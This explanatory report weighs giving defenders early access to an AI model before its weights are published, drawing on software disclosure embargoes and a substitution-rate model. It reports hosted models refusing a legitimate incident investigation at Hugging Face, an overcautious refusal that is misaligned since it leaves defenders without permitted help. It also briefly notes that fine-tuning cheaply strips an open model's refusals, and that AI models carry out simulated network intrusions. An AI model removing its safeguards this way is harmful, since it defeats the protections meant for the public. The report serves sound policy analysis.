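# Giving Defenders Early Access to an AI Model Before Its Weights Are Published

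## What a defender-first window is, and what has been tried

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders can use an AI model before its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The defenders might be software companies, operators of power grids and hospitals, or agencies that prepare for disease outbreaks. They use the time to fix weaknesses that the model could help an attacker exploit. When the window ends, anyone can download the model, including attackers. The idea comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker before telling the public. For AI models, it is still mostly a proposal.

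### Why nobody can recall published weights

Training an AI model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model turns its input into useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify. They prefer the term to "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code.

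With hosted access, the model runs on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can keep logs, block some requests, close an account or shut down the service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because the developer has none of these powers after that.

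Publishing a model's weights comes with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely. They can also change how the model behaves. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can cheaply remove those refusals. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an undated essay, the US developer Thinking Machines describes doing this to its own open-weight model, Inkling, to see what it could do without them. The company believes nobody should count on refusals as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight release. Licenses are weak protection too. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license terms forbade it.

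Supporters and critics of open weights agree that developers lose control of weights once they are released. In an industry letter defending open models, Microsoft (2026) accepted that released weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that once weights are out "they cannot be withdrawn". The two sides disagree about who gains more from open weights.

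### One ability, two uses

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites two results that show both uses in Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to carry out a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

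Even if attackers and defenders got such a model at the same time, defenders would have more to do. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and strike. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for the owners of thousands or millions of machines to install it. The model speeds up some of these steps far more than others. It can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital may still take much longer to restart its servers so the patch takes effect. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the attacker finishes first unless the defender has some compensating advantage.

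Microsoft draws the opposite conclusion from the same dual use. If attackers have advanced AI, it argues, defenders need models of comparable strength, and open models give those to many teams at once. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He worries most about biology, since a defense against a new virus can take years to build. A defender-first window draws on both positions by giving defenders a strong model first and publishing the weights for everyone later.

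### How the window differs from other kinds of release

Immediate open release gives defenders no head start. Under permanent hosted access, the weights never leave the provider, so the provider can keep monitoring for misuse, but defenders who need to run the model on their own machines cannot use it. In a trusted-access program, a developer gives vetted users a model, or some of its abilities, that others do not get. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programs for security professionals are examples, and both involve models whose weights stay private.

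A defender-first window can look exactly like a trusted-access program while it lasts, with the same security teams using the same kind of hosted service under the same contract. But if a trusted-access program ends with the hosted model opening to the public, the developer can still block requests to write attacks, and can tighten the rules if it has misjudged the danger. It can't correct a misjudgment this way after publishing the weights, so the protection a defender-first window is meant to produce has to be in place by the last day, or soon enough afterwards to matter.

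*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes a test. A window creates an exclusive head start only if the recipients, meaning the organizations or people admitted early, deploy their protection before the public release and before serious attackers obtain a substitute. A substitute is another route to much the same capability, such as a rival's model or stolen weights. A security team that has had the model for three months but fixed nothing has protected nobody, even if its access was exclusive.

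### From GPT-2 to "differential access"

The best-known attempt to use delay as a safety measure is the release of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It came in four sizes, and OpenAI at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August. The largest, with about 1.5 billion, followed on November 5 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), which by Commey's count was 264 days after the announcement.

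Some of what OpenAI did in those months resembled early access for defenders. According to OpenAI's timeline, the May release included a dataset of the larger models' output and a basic detector, so that others could learn to recognize machine-written text. Four universities and institutes also worked with the larger models, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface that let them generate samples. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect GPT-2's text. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model and what countermeasures might work. Cornell studied how readily people fall for such text, and the University of Oregon studied bias. Some of this research was useful to defenders, but none of the four partners took part to protect its own systems.

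It is hard to judge how much the delay achieved. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, though they admitted that they could not see what governments were doing. The smaller versions were public all that time, so the lack of observed misuse may only mean that few people wanted to misuse GPT-2. Meanwhile, students had replicated the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his version, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that it was possible. By November, others had released even larger language models, but OpenAI said that it kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

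Later writers considered who should get early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a large group of researchers led from Stanford University, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose the recipients, because auditors might keep quiet about embarrassing results if the developer could cut off their access. Toby Shevlane's work on "structured access" went further towards control. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls every use, which avoids the problem of recalling the weights because they are never published. A developer that intends to publish can use this method temporarily, but the weights may leak before the planned release. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, and they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Irene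 Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, moved the attention from keeping attackers out to getting defenders in. Its researchers say in Lawfare that they coined the term "differential access" for this. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches, which grow stricter as a model's hacking ability rises:

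- **Promote access** is for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available, possibly with open weights, and actively encourages defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access** is for the middle range. Vetted defenders get more than the public does, and the developer controls distribution.
- **Deny by default** is for the most dangerous abilities. Only a few selected defenders get in.

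Even at the strict end, some defenders have access, because shutting them all out would leave them unprepared if an attacker stole or built something similar. IAPS also suggested a standard head start of, for example, 90 days, in which major software developers could use new AI tools to search their own systems for flaws. This is very close to a defender-first window, but the scheme mainly matches the level of access to how dangerous a model is. Open weights are at the permissive end, for weaker models, and IAPS does not describe how a model that starts under "deny by default" would later have its weights published.

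### Who has proposed it as a step before open weights

Özcan and colleagues come closer to that question. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. Their employer, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, adds that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. Early access for defenders could fit into this tiered approach, but the proposals are much more about evaluating the model than about what defenders should do in the meantime.

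The clearest proposal comes from Thinking Machines, which itself publishes open-weight models. In the first stage, defenders would get "early inference access", meaning they could run the model without holding its weights, to find weaknesses and patch systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model on the company's servers, for instance to build better tools for finding flaws or filtering harmful requests. Safety researchers could examine the model's internals. The public would then get access through a monitored service, so the company could see how people try to misuse the model. The company would release the weights last.

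Thinking Machines does not promise that every model will reach the last stage. Progress depends on what the company learns about the model and on whether the outside world is ready for it. Its version therefore falls between a window with a fixed end and a trusted-access program with no set end. The company acknowledges that it has not yet answered the hard questions of what evidence should move a model to the next stage and how to measure readiness. It plans to publish a fuller framework.

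Two academic papers from 2026 analyze the same sequence. Commey compares a defender-first window that ends in open weights with three alternatives: controlled access, immediate open release with default safeguards, and immediate open release with almost none. Landolt and colleagues study a "pre-release to the defender alone" before any public release, hosted or open. They argue that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and that only a staggered release puts them ahead, because public release equips both sides at once and withholding leaves both with the older model. Both papers rely on mathematical models with simplified attackers and defenders, and neither studies a real defender-first window.

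### What open-weight developers have done

The gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has varied widely. The table shows the dates Commey collected for five releases, plus those for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Who could use it in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 5, 2019 | Research partners |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | Same day | No gap |
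| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Same day | No gap |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Same day | No gap |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | The public, as a hosted model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | October 23, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | The public, as a hosted model |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to the public eleven days before it published the weights, so defenders had no earlier access than anyone else. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, offered the model immediately through the company's website, apps and programming interface. A criminal who wanted help with an intrusion could sign up on the same day as a security team that wanted to prevent one. This is still the case most easily mistaken for a defender-first window, because the model was strong and its weights came out after the launch. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes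 Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the company's claim that K3 performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale.

Moonshot used the eleven days for another purpose. It wrote that it was working with companies that would host the model, and with maintainers of open-source software, so that K3 would run reliably elsewhere. That work seems to have gone well, since on July 27 Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering the model through one marketplace. *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on Hugging Face, where the weights would appear, showed a public countdown to the release. Until then Moonshot could at least watch its users and cut them off, which provided some protection but gave defenders no head start.

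In the autumn, Moonshot again released a hosted model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026) reported the hosted release on October 23, and "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) dates the public weights to November 4, twelve days later.

No open-weight developer is known to have given defenders access to a model before everyone else. A developer could have arranged this privately with a few security teams, but none of the release histories above describes a stage for defenders only. Thinking Machines gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, but their job was to test it for dangerous behavior and report back to the company. The company then published the weights, reasoning that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of models people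 could already download. By that reasoning, defenders didn't need a head start on Inkling, and the company has not yet tried its own proposal on a model for which they would need one.

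## The software embargo as a model, and where it stops fitting

The defender-first window was inspired by coordinated disclosure, a software security practice in which the finder of a flaw keeps it from the public until a set date. This period of secrecy is called the embargo. Security teams have run embargoes and argued about their length for decades, so anyone designing a window can learn from them. But much of their experience predates AI models that find flaws cheaply, and several well-known deadlines changed in 2026.

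### From a report to an installed fix

Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project responsible for the software. The vendor confirms the report by reproducing the problem and judges how serious it is. It then writes, tests and ships a patch. The finder publishes the details on the set date. Some users then install the patch within hours, while others never do. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats promoting deployment as a separate stage after publication, because a patch protects only the users who install it.

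The early steps can go quickly. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reported one in Windows on October 5, 2026, and Microsoft shipped the fix eight days later. Fixes for other products pass through more companies. After a chip maker fixes its driver, the phone maker has to build the fix into its own software before phone owners can install it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the wait between those companies the "upstream patch gap" and found that it considerably lengthens how long a flaw lasts.

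### How long the deadlines are, and why

CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws on to the affected vendors and publishes them 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule in October 2000, and it still applies. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, large organizations already find 45 days tough, and a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically make them faster. Waiting as long as the vendor likes is also dangerous, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often go public themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC publishes earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

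Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and Project Zero (2019) describes the results as not "particularly compelling". Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 95.5% of the reported flaws. One vendor's responses to reports about the same product became 40% faster over seven years. There was no comparison group, however, and vendors may also have sped up for other reasons.

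From 2021, if a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days of the report, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. It dropped this extension on November 13, 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls the new rule "Full 90". Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after the report, whenever the vendor ships a patch. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. For now, the change gives some users more time to install a patch and others less. If a vendor ships a patch on day 47, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 77. If it ships on day 90, its users lose the 30 days they would have had. Silvanovich wants a rule that software can apply automatically, because the team now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

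The team didn't go straight to 30 days because vendors warned that this would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also feared that some companies would see the deadline as hopeless and stop trying to meet it. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a few exceptions: seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using, immediate publication if someone else has published the details, and extra time where delay would prevent very large-scale harm. The team has granted extra time five times in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that stayed secret for 216 days.

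The linux-distros mailing list, a private list for organizations that package Linux for users, has the shortest of the three deadlines. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. The members need less time because they usually don't have to write the fix. Anyone reporting a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, must tell the kernel's security team and wait for its fix before telling the list.

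In *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (2012), the list's administrator, Solar Designer, also argued that a long embargo makes the quickest members hold back finished updates while others catch up, and leaves more time for leaks and rediscovery. A list member objected that a week was too short to prepare and test updates properly, and that everyone would miss the date. In practice, the median embargo was 6.7 days across the 139 reports Openwall recorded from January to October 2026. Some embargoes overran the limit, and the longest, for a report that someone finally posted in public under the heading "AI slop", lasted almost 58 days.

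These deadlines differ mainly because the work differs. Two weeks can be enough to package a finished fix but is far too short to redesign a processor. The length of a defender-first window likewise depends on what the recipients have to do in that time, and Project Zero's 90 days may not suit that work.

### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model the trade-off mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner who wants to minimize the total cost to society sets a protected period, during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch.

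If the protected period is zero, attackers learn of the flaw on the same day as the vendor, and users are exposed for as long as the patch takes to write. If it is unlimited, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the engineers while much of the damage from an attack falls on its customers. It therefore tends to patch later than would be best for society, and each extra day gives attackers another chance to find the flaw themselves. Lengthening the period from zero reduces the harm from early publication, but after a point it mostly lets the vendor delay, so the best deadline is somewhere in between. In the model, the planner shortens the protected period to make the vendor patch sooner, and sometimes the vendor releases the patch on the day of disclosure.

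When Arora and colleagues extended the model to let the vendor choose the quality of its patch, they found that a longer protected period does not always improve it, contrary to what vendors might argue. They also considered work-arounds, such as switching off a vulnerable feature until a patch arrives. If some users can do this, the planner can set a shorter deadline. But the total cost can rise, because users who protect themselves can leave the others worse off. A defender-first window could have the same effect if its recipients secured only their own systems and attackers turned to everyone else.

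*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds an attacker who must decide whether to search for unknown flaws. Disclosing a flaw here means releasing an update, which also reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the update. The paper concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the attacker little effort. In that case the attacker would probably have found the flaw anyway, whereas an update may otherwise reveal a flaw they would never have found. AI has made searching much easier, which strengthens the case for quick disclosure over long embargoes.

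### What AI has done to the embargo

According to Landolt and colleagues, an embargo works if three conditions hold. Attackers must not already know the flaw. The vendor must fix it before attackers find it on their own. And once the patch is out, attackers must need longer to turn it into an attack than users need to install it on most machines.

#### Whether attackers already know the flaw

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich warns that attackers with similar tools may find the same ones. In April 2026, maintainers of open-source software debated the problem on a public mailing list. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote as a coordinator for several large projects with a maximum embargo of 90 days. Stanley was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model was trivial for others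 to find, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, reasoning that someone else who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer. Tarreau (2026) quoted this reply and reported already working that way more and more. In May, Coopersmith (2026) listed projects whose maintainers seemed to be reaching the same view, including the Linux kernel and three widely used DNS servers, which are programs that translate web addresses.

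Others have shortened their embargoes without giving them up. CPANSec (2026), which handles flaws in packages for the Perl programming language, cut its default from 28 days to 14. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, set a 30-day deadline for reports from August 1. GNOME's announcement calls the kernel's policy of immediately publishing reports that seem AI-generated "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who may feel they must drop everything to fix the flaw.

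The maintainers are probably right about flaws that any model finds on the first attempt. They have less reason to treat every AI-found flaw this way, since some may take a stronger model, better tools or a long and expensive search. Their policies also rest on how they expect models to behave rather than on a count of how often attackers find the same flaws. Such a count is hard to make. Long before these changes, Project Zero accepted that attackers found flaws first often enough to matter, but that it could not know for certain when this had happened.

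#### Whether the fix comes before rediscovery

Vendors' repair times are easier to check. By November 3, 2026, Project Zero had listed 57 of the flaws it reported that year as resolved, in a median of 42 days. FreeType, a small open-source project for rendering fonts, resolved each of its four flaws within four days, while one flaw in an Imagination graphics chip took 101 days. Six other flaws were still open past the 90-day deadline.

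Under the 30-day deadline planned for 2028, Project Zero would have published 38 of these 57 before the vendor had finished. Even under the 60-day deadline, it would have published 21 too early for the vendor. These counts aren't a forecast, because Project Zero expects its deadlines to make vendors faster, as they have before, but they do show that many vendors would need to get much faster.

AI can write a patch quickly, but other steps may take longer. Apple released eight of the fixes in the list together on October 26, and Samsung released five on October 6. These companies seem to ship fixes in batches, so a finished patch can wait weeks for the next update. The same people also receive more reports because of AI. Stanley wrote that the volume of reports had left the projects' processes "bursting at the seams".

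#### Whether users install the patch in time

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the patch changed and work out the flaw. Landolt and colleagues report that the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. In July 2025, Project Zero still gave users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details. By November 2026, Silvanovich considered zero days "a reasonable, though imperfect" estimate of how long attackers need. In open-source software, a public fix can reveal the flaw before an official update exists. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a Linux embargo that ended after an outsider recognized what the public fix was for.

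As far as anyone can tell, installation has not sped up to match. Project Zero tries to record when the first user's device is known to have received each fix, but that date is unknown for 46 of the 57 resolved flaws.

AI has therefore weakened each condition, probably the last one most. This is an argument for shorter embargoes, since secrecy is now less useful. It is also the best argument for applying an embargo to the AI model itself. If attackers find flaws more easily because they have a strong model, defenders who get a stronger one first can find some flaws that attackers can't yet. Commey draws an explicit parallel with Arora and colleagues. An attacker who obtains a substitute for the model corresponds to one who rediscovers the flaw, and the protection that recipients put in place corresponds to the vendor's patch.

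### Where a model differs from a flaw

An embargo covers a known flaw, and the vendor is done writing the fix once a working one ships. A model can keep finding new flaws, both in code that defenders have already searched and in code that nobody has written yet. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other programs, reported four flaws to the linux-distros list in March 2026, six in April and another 18 in June. The list doesn't record how many of them AI found, but flaws clearly remained in this small, closely watched project after two rounds of fixes. When a defender-first window ends, recipients can have fixed only the flaws they found and had time to repair. A software buyer therefore can't ask whether the flaws a model can find are "fixed", as they could with a single bug.

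Each flaw that recipients find during the window also needs its own embargo, so a 90-day window leaves much less than 90 days for repairs. If vendors repair flaws in a median of 42 days, the 2026 figure, a flaw reported on day 48 has about an even chance of being fixed by the time the weights are published. A flaw reported in the last month will usually still be unfixed.

Early access to a model may also need to include more organizations than a software embargo does. An embargo can stay small because few people can write the fix, and their work reaches everyone who uses the software. The linux-distros list has 20 member organizations, whose updates run on a huge number of machines. A strong hacking model threatens much more than the products of a few vendors. A bank has programs that its own staff wrote, and a hospital may have old equipment connected to a badly configured network. No outside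 maintainer can patch those, so the bank and the hospital may need to use the model themselves or have someone use it for them.

Coordinators disagree about how many people to tell about even ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC may inform operators of critical infrastructure before publication if it believes they are at risk. Project Zero normally refuses to tell organizations that are merely affected, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is told. A developer planning an early-access window for a model faces a harder version of this choice, where a short list leaves most defenders unprepared but a long one is difficult to keep secret.

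A software embargo and early access to a model differ most on the day of publication. Publishing a software flaw helps attackers, but it also helps users protect themselves. They can judge how urgent the patch is, test whether it works, watch for attacks and switch off the vulnerable feature if there is no patch yet. Project Zero has argued that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws makes little short-term difference to attackers, because it usually reveals only one part of a working attack and a skilled attacker could have built something similar anyway. That argument is weaker now than when the team first made it, because AI has made the missing parts easier to build. Still, the danger is limited to one flaw and shrinks as users install the fix.

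A software embargo ends with a public warning about a danger that already existed, while a defender-first window ends with a release that adds to the danger, in the hope that defenders have become strong enough to cope. Attackers get a general tool for finding flaws, which remains useful after everyone has fixed whatever the early recipients reported. It also works against organizations that never heard about the window. Published weights help defenders too, especially those who were not given early access.

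This changes what a deadline does. In the model by Arora and colleagues, the planner represents society and uses the threat of publication to hurry a vendor who would otherwise delay. The threat is credible because publishing an unfixed flaw is unpleasant but tolerable. An AI developer is not a neutral planner, because it made the AI model and may gain or lose money from the timing of the release. If it releases the weights while hospitals are still exposed, the hospitals suffer the harm whether or not they caused the delay. A fixed date will still hurry recipients who can act, but it can't help defenders who were never given early access or who need more time than the developer has allowed.

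### What carries over

The most useful part of the software embargo to borrow is the order in which people are told. In the Linux system, the people who can write a fix hear first, then those who distribute it, then the public. An early-access window could follow the same order, admitting maintainers of widely used software first and the operators who must install their updates somewhat later. Operators who are not admitted could at least get a warning. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week of each report which product is affected and when the deadline expires, while withholding the technical details. Willis introduced this so that companies further down the chain could prepare for a fix. An AI developer could likewise announce the planned release date at the start, so that even a hospital without access to the model would have time to arrange staff and downtime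 for many patches.

Deadlines carry over in part. They work well for the individual flaws that recipients report during the window, since vendors have the same incentive to delay as in ordinary software disclosure. For the release of the weights, CERT/CC is the better precedent, because it sets a date in advance but also says what would make that date earlier or later. Project Zero's gradual move to 30 days is also a useful example, because it gives vendors more than a year's notice of how quickly they will have to work.

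The rules for joining linux-distros would suit a defender-first window with little change. An applicant must have a record of at least a year of fixing security problems and releasing the fixes within ten days of publication. Early notice of a week or two does little for users whose distributor is slow to fix things. A developer could likewise admit recipients who have shown that they can turn a warning into a working defense. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems, and may share it only with colleagues who need it for that work. They must also contribute, for example by testing patches or checking whether other software has the same flaw. That duty matters more in a defender-first window, because many people rely on a small number of recipients.

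Two Linux embargoes planned for about five days in May 2026 each ended within four hours. Once a flaw is public, the usual response is to publish the details officially, because attackers can already learn them and further secrecy would hurt only defenders. That response could backfire if a model's weights are stolen, because the thief may keep them private, and publishing them would then arm every other attacker. An early-access window can still copy the duty to report a leak. A member of the linux-distros mailing list who causes one must urgently tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate how far the information spread, and explain what will prevent another leak. The list also assigns one member, with another as backup, to watch public channels for early disclosure, so that discovering a leak doesn't depend on the person who caused it reporting it.

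## Testing whether holding back the weights delays attackers at all

Holding back a model's weights delays only people who have no substitute, just as an embargo on a security flaw works only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If attackers find a substitute faster than ordinary defenders do, the restriction mostly delays the defenders. Anyone designing a defender-first window should therefore start by asking whom it would delay, and by how much.

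### Three groups and their substitutes

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and well-funded criminal groups, have the resources to look for a way around the restriction. They might steal the weights, pay an intermediary for access to the hosted model, or train a copy on its outputs (distillation). They might also build a similar model or use one that a rival company has published.

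Opportunistic attackers would misuse a strong model if it were cheap and easy to get, but they wouldn't go to much trouble to get one. Their only realistic alternatives are models that anyone can already download or use through a website.

Many defenders are outside the program, such as maintainers of small software projects, hospital IT departments and local utilities. They have to stay within the law and usually within a small budget, so they can pay for a hosted model, download an older open one, or wait. But hosted models can refuse defensive work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, investigated an intrusion into its own systems and first turned to commercial hosted models, including some of the strongest available. These refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. Commey recounts that the team finished the job, which covered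 more than 17,000 recorded events, by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Nobody has counted how often providers turn defenders away like this.

A substitute for the withheld model only has to be good enough for the attacker's particular job. A rival model might find flaws just as well as the withheld one and still be much worse at carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. A designer therefore needs to determine separately, for each dangerous ability, whether holding back the weights delays attackers.

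### Who waits longer

Commey assumes that, under restriction, each group's wait for a substitute follows an exponential distribution. This means a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The distribution has one parameter, the substitution rate λ, and the average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 per year and wait 1.43 years.

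When an attacker has several independent routes, their rates add. Suppose theft would take two years on average, and waiting for a rival's release would take one. The rates are 0.5 and 1 per year, which add to 1.5, so the average wait for whichever comes first is eight months. A designer who considers only one route will overestimate the delay.

The first result compares how long each group has the capability, with later years counting for less. If the discount rate is ρ and a group's substitution rate is λ, the group's discounted time with access under restriction is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when their substitution rate exceeds the defenders' rate.

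In the baseline, ρ is 0.35, and having the model from the first day is worth 2.86 discounted years. Restriction leaves attackers with 2.09 of those years and defenders with 1.90, so both lose time but defenders lose more. Commey acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. It shows that an argument for withholding the weights has to count the delay to defenders as well as the delay to attackers, but it doesn't show that release would be better.

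The second result is how much capability release would add to each group by a chosen time t. Without release, a group has found a substitute by then with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release raises the probability of having the capability to one. It therefore adds q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would not yet have found a substitute.

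In one of Commey's examples, attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders a rate of 1.5, the model is equally useful to both, and the date is one year away. Attackers would wait five years on average, so there is an 81.9% chance that they would still lack the capability after a year. Defenders would wait eight months on average, so their chance is 22.3%. Release therefore adds 0.819 units of capability to attackers and 0.223 to defenders, a ratio of about 3.7, so withholding the weights holds back attackers more than defenders, as its supporters hope. The table compares this example with Commey's second one and with the result of putting the baseline values into the same formula.

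| Case | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Usefulness to attackers and defenders | Added to attackers by one year | Added to defenders by one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have few substitutes | 5 years | 8 months | 1 and 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Attackers are quick, and the model suits attack | 6 months | 2 years | 5 and 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |
| Baseline | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 1.10 and 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

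In the middle row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers slightly more because the model is five times as useful to them. If a model is much better at attack than at defense, waiting times alone aren't enough to determine which side release helps more.

Under the formula, a state agency that already has an adequate substitute gains nothing from release, so withholding the model doesn't hinder it and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. An opportunistic attacker with almost no chance of finding a substitute gains nearly the model's full usefulness, so a release that makes no difference to the state agency can still be dangerous.

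### Which policy comes out best

Commey ranks the four release policies in the table below by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm and a one-off penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

In a simplified version with only controlled access and broad release, there can be a threshold for the attackers' substitution rate above which release becomes better than control. But one option can also be better at every rate. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is bad enough, control is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If open access brings large enough benefits, release is better even when they find substitutes slowly.

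For the full comparison, Commey varied thirteen inputs together and calculated the best policy at 2,048 settings spread evenly over ranges chosen in advance. Commey then repeated the calculation with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of settings where it came out best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | About 24% |
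| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% in the first column is the share of settings at which safeguarded release won. It isn't the probability that safeguarded release is the right choice, because the settings cover the ranges evenly and nobody has measured how plausible each part of those ranges is. The second column shows how much the results depend on the choice of ranges. With the narrowest ranges, controlled access won at only 7.7% of settings and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%.

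Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were also close, with margins below 0.01 on Commey's welfare scale. The median margin across all settings was 0.227.

How the shares change with each input is more informative. Controlled access came out ahead at 25.3% of settings when attackers' substitution speed was in the slowest quarter of its range, and at 12.9% when it was in the fastest quarter. Opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect, raising the share for controlled access from 2.5% in its lowest quarter to 38.2% in its highest. The benefits of open access also mattered more than substitution speed. So even within this model, finding out how fast sophisticated attackers can get around a restriction only partly settles whether controlled access is better.

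### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

One way for an attacker to get a substitute is to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a model as good as today's best closed one. Evaluators can use public records to measure how long that has taken in the past.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also used a longer test, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly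 seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In its own tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2 to the same February model, Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

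#### Kimi K3 and the limits of general measures

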